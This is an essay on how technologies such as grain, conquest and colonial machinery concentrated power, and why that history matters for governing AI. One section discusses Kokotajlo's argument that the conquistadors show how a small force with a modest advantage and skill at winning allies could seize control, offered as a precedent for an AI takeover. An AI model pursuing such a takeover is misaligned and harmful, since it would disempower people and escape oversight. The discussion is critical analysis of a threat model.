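# How technologies have concentrated power, and why that history matters for governing AI

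## What power is, and why AI researchers are told to study it

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people have to agree to a major decision, or when everyone else becomes less able to resist it. Historians and social scientists have long studied how this happens. Technology often contributes, because a new weapon, crop or machine can help some people command others and make it harder for those others to refuse. More recently, people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence have taken up the subject, and some fear that a small group could use AI to gain lasting, unchecked power over everyone else. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) describes the extreme case as one in which AI lets a few actors disempower most people, and nobody can contest or reverse the result afterwards.

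People disagree about how much an AI researcher needs to know about any of this. In April 2026 a blogger published a reading list for newcomers to AI safety, *If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training*. The blogger wrote that too many people in the field are "desperately naive about the game of power" and need a moral and philosophical grounding in what is at stake. The blogger recommended some older texts to provide it, but complained that their authors describe a terrible problem at length and then offer no answer.

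When the list appeared on a discussion forum, one commenter objected that people had already explored the problem in enough detail. Once AI does mental work more cheaply than humans, the commenter argued, most people can no longer earn anything by their labour and so lose their influence on the economy. The commenter thought the remaining tasks were to solve AI alignment, the technical work of making AI systems do what their designers intend, and then to convince decision-makers to use the solution. AI governance is the work of settling, through laws, institutions and agreements, who may build and use such systems and for what. The commenter could see how mathematics might help with alignment, but not how reading about governance would, except perhaps for striking deals with AI systems that are only partly aligned.

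The commenter is probably right that reading history won't repair a training method. But "convince decision-makers" is a big step, and planning for it means asking which decision-makers to convince, what would persuade them, and who could stop them if they preferred to keep the solution for themselves. Anyone who answers these questions is already relying on some theory of power, and it may as well be one that people have argued over and tested.

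### Power to and power over

The word "power" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. "Power to" is the ability to bring something about. In *Basics of Studying Power*, the American sociologist Domhoff starts from a definition of this kind, the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1938 phrase "the ability to produce intended effects". "Power over" is the ability to get others to do or accept what they otherwise would not. Villagers who dig a well together gain "power to". If one of them later fences the well and sets terms for drawing water, that person gains "power over" the rest. Domhoff points out that a group that could not produce anything together would have nothing worth fighting over.

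The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the likelihood that someone in a social relationship can get his way even when others resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* treats this as the classic formulation of "power over". In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl made the idea more exact. If he stood on a street corner and commanded all drivers to keep to the right, they would do so, but he would have no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends the same traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers, because they would otherwise have gone straight on.

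Dahl turned this into a small formula. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B does something if A acts, and *p*₂ the probability that B does it if A does nothing. The amount of A's power over B, for that particular action and response, is

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

His example was a student with one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request changes nothing, so *M* is 0. A threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, so *M* is 0.98. *M* can also be negative, as when a son goes swimming because his father asked him to stay and mow the lawn.

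Researchers seldom know the probabilities in real cases, but the formula is still useful because it makes them ask what would have happened anyway. Dahl imagined a company president whose top officials immediately carry out every new policy. The president seems powerful until someone discovers that the head of sales had suggested each policy beforehand.

### Winning decisions, setting the agenda, shaping wants

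For *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions in New Haven about urban renewal, schools and party nominations. He counted who got proposals adopted or blocked. Different people won on different issues, and he took this as evidence that no single elite ran the city. Lukes argues in *Power* (2005, first published in 1974) that such a count captures only one of three dimensions of power.

One form of power is getting your way when people disagree about a decision. Suppose a bakery owner wants the staff to work on Sundays. The bakers object at a staff meeting, the owner insists, and on Sunday everyone turns up. An observer could record each of these events.

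Now suppose the owner runs the meetings and fills them with oven repairs and holiday cover, so Sunday work never comes up. The bakers complain about it in the changing room, but the visitor records no conflict and therefore no power. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, two critics of Dahl, called this "nondecision-making", in which those who benefit from existing arrangements suppress a demand before it can come up for a decision. Lukes treats this control of the agenda as a second dimension of power. Bachrach and Baratz insisted that a researcher must find a grievance somewhere, even if only in the changing room. If nobody complained at all, they saw no way to tell real agreement from enforced agreement.

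Lukes argues that power can also shape what people want, and that it is "at its most effective when least observable". After years of hearing that the bakery is a family and that a good baker never watches the clock, the staff may volunteer for Sundays and think less of the one colleague who won't. (Kwantlen Polytechnic University's *Dimensions of power*, an open textbook, has a similar example about unpaid overtime.) An observer would now have nothing to record in the meeting or the changing room, because the owner has shaped what the bakers want.

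But the bakers may volunteer because they like the work, or the money. The political scientist Nelson Polsby complained that an analyst who claims to know a group's "real" interests can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him, and no evidence could prove him wrong. Other writers doubt that whole populations stay fooled for long. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that workers consent to capitalism because they gain materially from it, and James Scott, who studied slaves, serfs and peasants, thought that they often only pretend to consent while resisting in secret. Lukes accepts part of both points but maintains that claims about the shaping of wants can be tested. Without a test, the claim that the bakers have been taught to want the work is a guess. One test is whether they go on volunteering after the owner sells up and the speeches about family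 stop. If they do, the case for hidden power is weak.

### Four sources of power

The bakery owner's power comes from paying the wages. For whole societies, *The Sources of Social Power* (Mann, 1986) distinguishes four sources of power, each a kind of organization. Ideological power belongs to those who organize meaning, norms and ritual, as churches do. Economic power comes from organizing how people extract, make, distribute and consume things. Military power is the organization of "concentrated lethal violence". (Mann, a sociologist, had first written "coercion", but then realized that a boss who threatens dismissal also coerces, without soldiers.) Political power is the central regulation of a territory, which only a state carries out, through its courts, councils and ministries.

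Many sociologists object to the split between military and political power. The historian Perry Anderson argued that the state has no special power and rests on a mixture of force and belief. Mann replies that many armed forces have had no state behind them, including feudal levies, guerrillas and the private army of the British East India Company. He concedes that the most violent states, such as the Nazi and Stalinist ones, fused military and political power. The distinction seems well worth keeping when studying coups and conquests, because a general who overthrows a government uses military power to gain political power.

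The other sources of power also convert into one another. Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, compares power to energy in physics, which changes form and has no basic form from which the others derive. Following Mann, he gives an example from medieval Europe. From the twelfth century on, merchants were trading over longer distances and wanted protection from bandits and petty lords. They lent money to kings, who used it to raise larger armies and hold larger territories, where merchants could trade more safely. So economic power became military power, then political power, and some of it came back to the merchants as profit.

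A change in technique can also force a conversion of power. Between 1302 and 1315, disciplined infantry with spears beat mounted nobles in several battles. Until then, the nobles had dominated the peasantry with their own armed force. Now they had to turn to the state for full-time foot soldiers to protect their land.

Mann offers this as a model and denies that it is a law of history. Researchers can use it to check that they have looked at all four sources before deciding which mattered.

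### Why concentration is hard to measure

Dahl explained why there is no single number for how concentrated power is. He could get ten students to come in for a Friday afternoon examination when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. The two cases differ in the number of people, the kind of behaviour and the change in probability, and Dahl saw no sound way to combine these to decide whether he or the police had more power.

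The same difficulty arises among people who hold the same job. Dahl and two colleagues ranked thirty-four US senators by their influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. Senator McCarran came last on foreign policy and seventh on taxes and the economy, while Senator Magnuson tied for first on foreign policy and landed near the bottom on taxes. Even these ranks are unreliable because of what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who guessed which side would win, and voted with it, would score as highly influential.

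Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs. Domhoff lists four: who has most of what people value, who holds the important posts, who wins disputes, and who has a reputation for power. All of them can mislead. The powerful may pass some benefits to people with less power, an official may have an impressive title but no real authority, and part of a decision may stay hidden. Domhoff advises using several signs and checking whether they agree.

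They may well not. Imagine an island where ten rich families own 60% of the land, and a law passes only if the heads of all ten agree to it. When ordinary islanders dislike a law, they refuse to bring in the harvest. Half of the laws they fight this way fail, and one in ten would have failed even without the refusal, so by Dahl's formula their power to stop a law is 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4.

Ten years later, a governor has taken sole control of lawmaking and broken up the big estates to win support. The islanders have their own grain and can hold out longer, so they defeat seven in ten of the laws they fight. After another ten years, the governor has gone, and the laws are made by a council of twelve members who each have a veto. But the rich families have bought the land back and hire harvesters from the mainland, and the islanders now defeat only two in ten of the laws they fight.

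| | Land held by the ten richest families | People who must agree to a law | Islanders' power to stop a law (*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 10 | 0.4 |
| Year 10 | 30% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Year 20 | 70% | 12 | 0.1 |

Power on the island was most concentrated in year 10, under the governor, if we measure concentration by the number of people who must agree. By land or by the islanders' ability to resist, it was most concentrated in year 20, when the island had more veto holders than ever. Both the number of people who must agree and the ability of others to resist are part of the definition of concentration, so we should report which of them changed and in which direction.

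If the worry is unchecked power, the last column probably matters most, because a ruler can confiscate wealth from people who cannot resist, and a veto lasts only as long as somebody would enforce it. It is also the hardest column to fill in. By year 30 the islanders may have stopped refusing because it never works, and a visitor who counted harvest strikes would wrongly conclude that they were content.

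### Why rulers need other people

The islanders had some hold over the governor because somebody had to bring in the harvest. The idea that rulers depend on the people they rule is old. In about 1552, a French law student named Étienne de La Boétie asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* why whole nations put up with one tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him". He argued that guards don't explain it, since more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. In his view, a tyrant stays in power through a chain of people who profit from his rule. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand profit under the six hundred by governing provinces and handling money, and so on down to millions. La Boétie's remedy was for people to withdraw their consent.

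Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always have force on their side because they outnumber their rulers, who have only opinion to support them. He applied this to even the harshest military governments. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion". Hume used "opinion" to mean the belief that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. He thought fear was secondary, because one man's bodily strength reaches only a little way, and the rest of his power depends on what we think of him or what we presume others think.

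That last clause helps explain why La Boétie's remedy is hard to carry out. A soldier may despise the ruler and still obey because he expects the man beside him to obey. The first soldier to refuse will be punished, but the hundredth may not be. Lukes reproduces a list by the sociologist Charles Tilly of reasons why subordinates comply. It includes what they stand to lose by rebelling, force and habit, rewards, attachment to things like esteem and identity, and ignorance of their own interests. Tilly also allowed that many subordinates are resisting covertly. His final entry was "all of the above", and Lukes agrees.

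The weaker of two claims here is that one person cannot coerce a nation unaided, which is nearly self-evident. A ruler needs many people who could refuse, such as soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, and this report calls that need dependence on cooperation. The stronger claim is that this dependence protects the ruled, which neither essay establishes. Hume's sultan needed the opinion of his soldiers but could apparently do without everyone else's. Whether the ruled are protected depends largely on how many helpers a ruler needs, whether they can refuse together, and how easily the ruler can replace them, as the island's landowners replaced their harvesters.

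Stead and Hobbs include the stronger claim in their account of what AI might change. They write that in the past, heads of state relied on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and ordinary people kept a stake in their societies because rulers needed their labour, military service and cooperation in government. They give no cases to support this historical generalization. The seven cases from grain to the atomic bomb test it. If it is right, a technology should concentrate power most where it lets rulers do without people who could refuse. A technology that concentrated power while rulers still needed just as many helpers would count against it.

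## Grain and the first states

People in New Guinea began farming at about the same time as people in Egypt, around 5000 to 4500 BCE. The Egyptians later had kings, tax collectors and a large state. The New Guineans grew bananas, taro and yams, and thousands of years later they still lived in small communities that no outside ruler taxed. So farming alone can't explain where the first rulers appeared.

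The usual explanation for the first states, argued by Adam Smith, Friedrich Engels and, more recently, Jared Diamond, is that farmers came to grow more food than they needed, and the surplus fed kings, soldiers and officials. New Guinea also fits this view poorly. The sweet potato arrived there from America in the seventeenth century and quickly became the main food. Harvests and population grew, and people slaughtered pigs at festivals to show off their wealth. But the highlands remained divided among warring tribes, and no state formed.

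### What a tax collector wants from a crop

James C. Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that the kind of crop mattered more than the amount. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he asked why there had been no lentil, yam or potato states. He answered that cereals are easy to tax. Wheat, barley, rice, millet and maize grow above ground in fixed fields, ripen at a predictable time and keep well. An official can look at a field, estimate the harvest and return when it is ripe to take a share. Cassava and yams can stay hidden in the soil until the farmer wants to eat them, and they rot soon after they are dug up.

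This property is called appropriability, meaning how easily others can see, seize and store what people produce. Farmers have sometimes chosen crops with it in mind. When Spanish armies marched through Europe during the Dutch wars of the sixteenth century, villagers along the route found that they could survive by leaving their potatoes in the ground, because soldiers wouldn't dig for food while there was grain in the barns. In modern Malawi, many single women grow bitter, toxic cassava because thieves prefer the sweet kind, even though the bitter kind takes far more work to prepare.

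According to the Australian Book Review, Scott held that early states were fragile, suffered from epidemics and kept much of their population through "forms of bondage". He did not think people had flocked to the grain states.

### Two villages

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The origin of the state*, turned the idea into an economic theory and tested it. They think taxation created the surplus that farmers in early states produced. Following Thomas Malthus, they reason that when people have more food than they need, the population grows until it consumes the excess. Hunters also got better at hunting over the millennia, and their numbers grew, but they still had no kings.

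Suppose a village of 100 families lives on barley. Each family needs 10 sacks a year and harvests exactly 10, so there is no surplus. But the whole harvest comes in within a few weeks and is stored in barns, where a warlord's men can seize it. They take 160 of the 1,000 sacks, which leaves 8.4 per family. Some people starve or leave. The remaining families have more land each, so they harvest more each. In this example, each family harvests 20 − *N*/10 sacks, where *N* is the number of families. When the village is down to 80 families, each harvests 12 sacks, or 960 in all. The warlord takes his 160, every family keeps the 10 it needs, and the population stops falling. His yearly seizures keep the population small enough for the village to produce a surplus, which can feed 16 families of soldiers and clerks.

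A cassava village on land that yields twice as much food might grow to 200 families, who eat the equivalent of 2,000 sacks a year, so again nothing is left over. They dig up what they need every few days. If each family has three days' food in the house, the warlord's men will find the equivalent of about 16 sacks, and much of that will rot on the way home. The warlord could move in and have the villagers feed him, as a local chief might, but he couldn't use their crop to feed an army somewhere else.

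In their formal model, Mayshar and colleagues add bandits and let farmers choose between cereals and root crops. Bandits and tax collectors can take cereals but not roots. A state survives only if its taxes cover the fixed cost of keeping bandits away. Farmers grow cereals only where the extra yield over roots makes up for what bandits or tax collectors take, and a state can exist only in such places. Even very fertile land won't support a state if roots yield nearly as much there as cereals.

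Farmers in the model are better off with a selfish ruler than with bandits. This result depends on the assumption that the ruler sets a tax rate and sticks to it, but the farmers have no obvious way to make him do so.

### Testing crops against hierarchy

The first test used an atlas that ranks more than 1,200 pre-colonial societies on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Rulers might have made people grow grain, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the economists predicted each society's crop from soil and climate, using the gap in calories per hectare between the best cereal and the best root crop. They estimated that relying on cereals raised a society by about 1.2 levels, roughly the step from a large chiefdom to a state. The estimate was 0.8 levels when they controlled for many other factors. Land fertility had no detectable effect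 once they accounted for cereals.

They then scored the territory of each modern country as it was governed in AD 450, from 0 (no authority above the tribe) to 1 (a government above that level), and compared the scores with where the wild relatives of today's crops grow. The average score was 0.38. Territories with wild cereals but no wild root crops scored about half a point higher than territories with neither, while territories with both scored no higher than those with neither. This is perhaps their most telling result, because it suggests that people who had a choice avoided cereals, which others could take.

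Neither comparison can rule out some hidden feature of grain-growing regions that also favours states. The spread of crops after Columbus's voyages helped to address this problem. Before 1492, the Americas had only one of the eleven main cereals, maize, but three of the four main root crops: cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes. The Old World had the other ten cereals but only one of the roots, yams. When the crops crossed the Atlantic, the advantage of cereals over roots changed more in some places than in others. The economists followed 151 countries at fifty-year intervals from 1000 to 1950 and compared each with its own past, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as mountains. Where the advantage of cereals rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between cases), the score rose by 0.19, or by 0.27 when they also allowed for changes in fertility. Fertility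 again had no significant effect.

But Europeans were conquering much of the world at the same time. Leaving out colonies shrank the effect by about a third, though it remained statistically significant. The timing is also odd, because most of the rise in hierarchy came in the sixteenth century, and Mayshar and colleagues themselves write that farmers in Europe and Africa adopted the American crops only in the seventeenth. They answer that conquest can't explain why cereals mattered and fertility didn't. That is a fair reply, but some of the measured effect may still come from conquest.

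Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and modelled the order in which farming practices and states appeared along its branches. They found that grain most likely came before states. The estimated rate at which states emerged was zero without grain and low but positive with it. Taxes also followed grain, with half of the grain-growing societies levying them, compared with 23% of the others. Writing followed taxes, which fits Scott's view that officials first adopted it to record who had paid. The results on taxes and writing are less certain because only 83 societies had data on taxation.

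The grain theory has exceptions. Opie and Atkinson had data on the main food source of 90 states, and 14 of these relied mainly on something other than grain, including ten that relied on roots or tubers. Most were small states in tropical Africa. Mayshar and colleagues argue that societies living on roots never got beyond chiefdoms, and they dispute three supposed cases of large states that lived on roots. "Never" looks too strong, but large states without grain seem to be very rare.

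### When the river moved

Some of the world's first states formed in southern Iraq. Barley was the staple across the region, so it can't explain why states formed in one part of the plain rather than another. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) argues that people there set up governments because they needed to cooperate.

The plain gets too little rain for farming, so around 3000 BCE people could farm only near a river. They lived in lineages, large kin groups that settled their own disputes. In about 2850 BCE, a river broke through its banks during a flood and took a new course. Farmers upstream of the break kept their water, but those downstream lost theirs and could keep farming only by digging canals so long that several lineages had to agree to them.

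This made it possible to test two ideas about why states form. If strong men create states to take from farmers, states should appear where the river still runs and there is a harvest to take. If people create states to solve shared problems, states should appear where the river has moved away. Allen and colleagues divided the plain into squares five kilometres wide. Over five periods between 3900 and 2700 BCE, they compared changes in the squares that lost the river with changes in the squares whose water supply stayed the same.

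Losing the river raised a square's chance of belonging to a state by 14 percentage points, compared with an average of 6% over the whole period. Almost all of this increase came from new states, such as Nippur and Umma, rather than the growth of old ones. The chance of having a canal rose by 12 points, and the chance that the nearest city had a defensive wall rose by 11. The effect on state membership was 22 points where one canal could serve several villages, but there was no effect where each village would have needed its own. That difference is hard to explain if states arose purely from plunder.

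The evidence for consent is weaker. Allen and colleagues count a city as receiving tribute if archaeologists have found clay tablets there, because most surviving tablets record such payments. The chance of finding tablets rose by 21 percentage points, but proof of payment doesn't show whether people paid willingly. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 932 squares in the main comparison include only five new states. And Uruk had public buildings by about 3900 BCE, a thousand years before the river moved, so the river's move can't explain the first government on the plain.

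Both accounts can be true, because they compare different things. Mayshar and colleagues ask why states arose in grain regions and seldom in root regions. Allen and colleagues ask where new states arose within one grain region. Once people had dug a canal, they had barley to store again, and whoever controlled the water had power over everyone downstream. The lineages may well have agreed to a common leader to share out water, then found that his successors could tax them whether or not they agreed. Allen and colleagues allow for something like this, noting that historians see popular assemblies disappear and slavery become more central from about 2000 BCE. Even so, later kings and empires did not only take from their subjects, since canals were still built when rivers moved under their rule.

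ggd.world's *The Origins of States* objects that a choice between coordination and compulsion leaves out the slaves and concubines whom early states captured. These captives probably never had a say. Lineage heads could agree to build a canal and have captives dig it.

The same article reports a rival explanation by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who conclude that states arose in rich places that were hard to leave, and that the type of crop was not decisive. In 1970 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro had similarly argued that defeated villagers in the Amazon could flee and live about as well elsewhere, while desert, mountains and sea trapped those in Peru. Mayshar and colleagues reply that Pacific islanders had nowhere to go either, yet their societies stayed comparatively simple. The islanders grew root crops, while farmers in Peru's valleys grew maize. Still, being able to leave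 surely mattered. Allen and colleagues point out that Iraqi farmers who lost a river would usually have become nomads, and they think this is why states were so rare.

### Irrigation and despotism

Karl Wittfogel's *Oriental Despotism* (1957) gave canals a bad reputation in political history. It argued that farming in great river valleys required huge irrigation works, that only a strong central authority could build and run them, and that such an authority became despotic.

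The evidence fits poorly with the idea that irrigation led to the first states. Critics found that local communities in early civilizations built irrigation works before any powerful central state existed, and usually kept managing them afterward. In early Iraq, the government coordinated canal upkeep but lineages did the work, and the head of the ruling lineage had no enforceable authority over individuals in other lineages. Opie and Atkinson found that intensive farming, which includes irrigation, was as likely to result from a state as to cause one.

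But Wittfogel was right that irrigation and autocracy tend to go together. Economists led by Jeanet Bentzen found in 2017 that places suited to irrigation had more inequality in the past and have more authoritarian governments today. The same year, Mayshar, Moav and the economist Zvika Neeman explained this by reversing Wittfogel's argument. Farmers could build canals without a despot, but a later despot could use the canals, like the farmers' barns, to control them.

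### Did inequality follow from farming?

Some inequality is older than the farming of domesticated crops. People in the Jordan Valley built a large communal storage pit in about 9000 BCE, when they were still sowing wild cereals. Differences in house size and between graves suggest that some families there were already passing on wealth. In California, foragers who came to depend on dried salmon settled in permanent villages and developed more complex societies without farming. Storage seems to be the common factor, but it didn't always lead to a central store. At Çatalhöyük, a dense village in what is now Turkey, families kept their grain in their own homes between about 7500 and 6000 BCE.

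Larger farming societies did not always end up with a despot either. In Nautilus' *What Archaeology Reveals About the Rise of All-Powerful Rulers*, an archaeologist recalls learning as a student in the 1970s that early states had controlled the economy. But the archaeologist's later digs in Mexico and Central America showed that almost every house had made something for exchange, and there were no storehouses where a ruler could have hoarded goods.

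Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, checked this on a larger scale with 40 cases from 31 past societies. They scored each case for autocracy using archaeological and written evidence, such as whether the palace was more than five times the size of an average house and whether ordinary people had an open space to gather in. Population size was only weakly related to the score. More autocratic societies tended to be more unequal, but the strongest link was with how rulers funded their government. Rulers who relied on outside revenue were more autocratic than those who taxed their own population broadly. A summary on the website Resilience lists the outside sources as minerals, long-distance trade, coerced labour and war.

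This can be reconciled with the idea that taxable grain gave rulers their power. Taxing grain takes collectors, guards, clerks and, above all, many farmers who stay and sow again next year. Grain made it harder for each farmer to refuse, but the ruler still depended heavily on cooperation. A king with a silver mine and captives to work it needed far fewer willing people. The 40 cases don't show whether autocracy came before or after the mines and wars, since an autocrat may find it easier to seize a mine or start a war.

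## Small forces that conquered large societies: conquistadors, chartered companies and the Congo

A small group of outsiders can sometimes take over a state built by others, along with its taxes and labour. On 16 November 1532, the Spanish conquistador Francisco Pizarro met the Inca king Atahualpa in the town square of Cajamarca, Peru. According to Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*, Pizarro's 168 Spaniards massacred the king's guards and took him prisoner. Atahualpa's empire had 8 to 10 million people, but Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, puts the number of ethnic Incas at about 100,000. A small group therefore already ruled the empire before the Spaniards came.

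Thirteen years earlier, Hernán Cortés had landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. In 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a nearby city-state. Cortés began the final assault in May 1521. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) puts his army at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, which means about 99% of it was native.

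### Allies, steel and smallpox

Tlaxcala had held out against the Aztec empire for decades. *Native conquistadors* (Carballo, 2021) describes how its warriors fought the Spaniards in September 1519 and then joined them. In Mexico at the time, a victorious city usually took tribute from its neighbours and left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans probably expected something similar from Spain, but Spain meant to rule directly. Tlaxcala still kept some self-government for the rest of the century.

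Historians have come to doubt that a few Spaniards conquered Mexico. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books and calls it misleading to ask how a small group defeated huge empires. One of the books, by Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the region's peoples.

Still, the Spaniards must have brought something that made them worth joining, and it was probably their steel swords rather than their guns. Pizarro had only a dozen guns, according to Diamond in *The Conquest of the Incas*, and they were slow to load. The historian Matthew Restall argues, in a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), that gunpowder often got too damp to fire and that the Spaniards did most of their killing with steel swords. Native warriors had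 clubs and blades of obsidian, a brittle volcanic glass, and a Spaniard could fight them for hours and come away with light wounds. Restall names disease, native disunity and steel as the main causes of the conquest, and thinks Cortés and Pizarro would very likely have failed if any one of the three had been missing. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, agrees about the sword but argues that Restall is less convincing when he plays down the other Spanish weapons.

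Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with a second Spanish expedition, which the governor of Cuba had sent to replace Cortés. According to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, the disease took five months to spread from the coast to the capital, where it killed the new ruler, Cuitláhuac. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that the epidemic killed 5 to 8 million people. But Cortés had taken the previous emperor hostage and won over Tlaxcala before it began, so smallpox can explain only the later part of his success. Epidemics in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million people, which may have helped Spain keep control of Mexico, but they came too late to explain the conquest.

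Disease reached Peru before Pizarro did. EBSCO's *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru* reports that the Inca ruler Huayna Capac died in 1525, probably of smallpox, and that two of his sons then fought over the throne. One of them, Atahualpa, had only just won when the Spaniards seized him.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay about the conquistadors at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He argued that they show a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better" than its opponents'. He was answering people who assumed that an AI system would need overwhelming technology to take over the world.

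Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. He concludes that the Spaniards also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

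Kokotajlo guessed that if this was right, there should be a third case from the same place and time. He then found Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, and no plague helped him. But he took ports, which he could supply and defend from the sea, and never tried to rule an empire inland.

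Readers objected most strongly about the role of disease. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this qualification after reading three long histories. He has a point, since an epidemic that killed nine in ten of the Incas' subjects would still have left at least 800,000 people facing 168 Spaniards. But losing its ruler, his heir and many of its commanders weakens an empire much more than the number of deaths suggests, because nobody knows whose orders to follow.

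A second objection is that we remember successful expeditions more than failed ones. Kokotajlo wrote that the conquistadors did not have many failures compared with their successes. Restall, in the passage on steel, says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, and gives the early attempts on Yucatán as an example. Asked about this at a talk, later published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo estimated that up to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. These failures don't refute his claim that such conquests are "occasionally" possible, but that claim tells us little about the odds for any one attempt.

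The allies are a bigger problem, because they cast doubt on whether the force was small. In the talk, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey you, in which every victory brings more allies for the next battle. This seems right, and it helps explain the conquests. Cortés had to stay at the head of a coalition whose members distrusted one another more than they distrusted him, rather than defeat millions of people with 500 men. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with those allies. So the cases support a narrower claim, that a modest advantage can be enough to take over a divided society whose people already resent their rulers.

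### The East India Company

English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its royal charter gave it a monopoly on English trade there, and it later gained the right to raise troops and make war. For a century and a half it mostly traded from coastal forts, buying cloth and spices with the permission of Indian rulers.

The East India Company became a ruler through a plot. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the Company's soldiers, about two thirds of them Indian, against an army of about 50,000 under Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal. But Clive had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's commanders, and the Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal, supported the plot. Mir Jafar commanded a large part of the army and kept it out of the fighting, and the Company made him ruler of Bengal in return.

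In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring Bihar and Orissa. More than 20 million people lived there. Until then, the Company had shipped silver from Britain to pay for Indian cloth. Now it could use Bengal's taxes to buy the cloth and pay its soldiers. The Company controlled its army directly, unlike medieval merchants, who had lent money to kings who raised armies.

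Regular taxes also gave the Company good credit. Indian bankers lent to it because it paid its interest, and the loans let it pay its soldiers on time, which many of its rivals could not do. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men, nearly all of them Indian. Better weapons explain less of this growth than one might expect, because rival states such as Mysore, in southern India, hired European officers and cast their own cannons. The British copied Mysore's iron-cased rockets, and in 1780 Mysore's army destroyed a Company force at Pollilur.

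The people of Bengal had little power over their new rulers. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million people, and perhaps several million. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor, reported in 1772 that the Company had still collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, because officials had used force to keep revenue up.

In 1772 the Company could not pay its debts and asked the British government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which set up a governor-general and council under some government oversight. An Act of 1784 put the Company's political decisions under a government board in London, and Acts in 1813 and 1833 took away its monopolies and then its trade. Parliament also impeached Hastings for his conduct in India but acquitted him in 1795, after a seven-year trial. More people in London now had to agree to the Company's decisions,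 but Indians, who had no vote, were no better able to resist them.

The Company's soldiers could refuse to serve it, and in 1857 most of its Bengal army mutinied. The British needed more than a year, and the help of other Indian soldiers, to put down the rebellion. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858. It then raised the share of British soldiers to about one in three and gave them most of the artillery, to make a second mutiny less dangerous.

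### What the new machines changed

The Company conquered much of India with muskets and sailing ships, but in most of Africa, Europeans held little more than coastal posts until the second half of the nineteenth century. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argues that historians had paid too much attention to why Europeans wanted empires and too little to how they became able to afford them. Each of the inventions he describes removed a different obstacle.

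Steamboats let navies take guns inland. Sailing warships could bombard a port but struggled to travel upriver. In 1842, during the First Opium War, British steamers towed a fleet up the Yangtze to its junction with the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. China agreed to peace terms the next month.

In West Africa, malaria had kept Europeans out more effectively than any army. Headrick reports that between a quarter and three quarters of newly arrived Europeans used to die within a year. In 1841, about a third of the Europeans on a British steamboat expedition up the Niger died. In 1854, the crew of another expedition up the river took quinine every day, and all the Europeans came back alive. As quinine came into regular use, the first-year death rate fell to between 5 and 10%.

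Soldiers with breech-loading rifles, which load from the rear of the barrel, could reload lying down and fire several times as fast as before. The Maxim gun of 1884 fired about ten bullets a second. At Omdurman, in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, the British general Herbert Kitchener's army fought about 50,000 followers of the Mahdist state, which then ruled the country. In five hours it killed about 11,000 of them and lost fewer than 50 men. None of Cortés's battles was this one-sided, and here technology explains most of the result. Even so, about two thirds of Kitchener's roughly 26,000 soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese.

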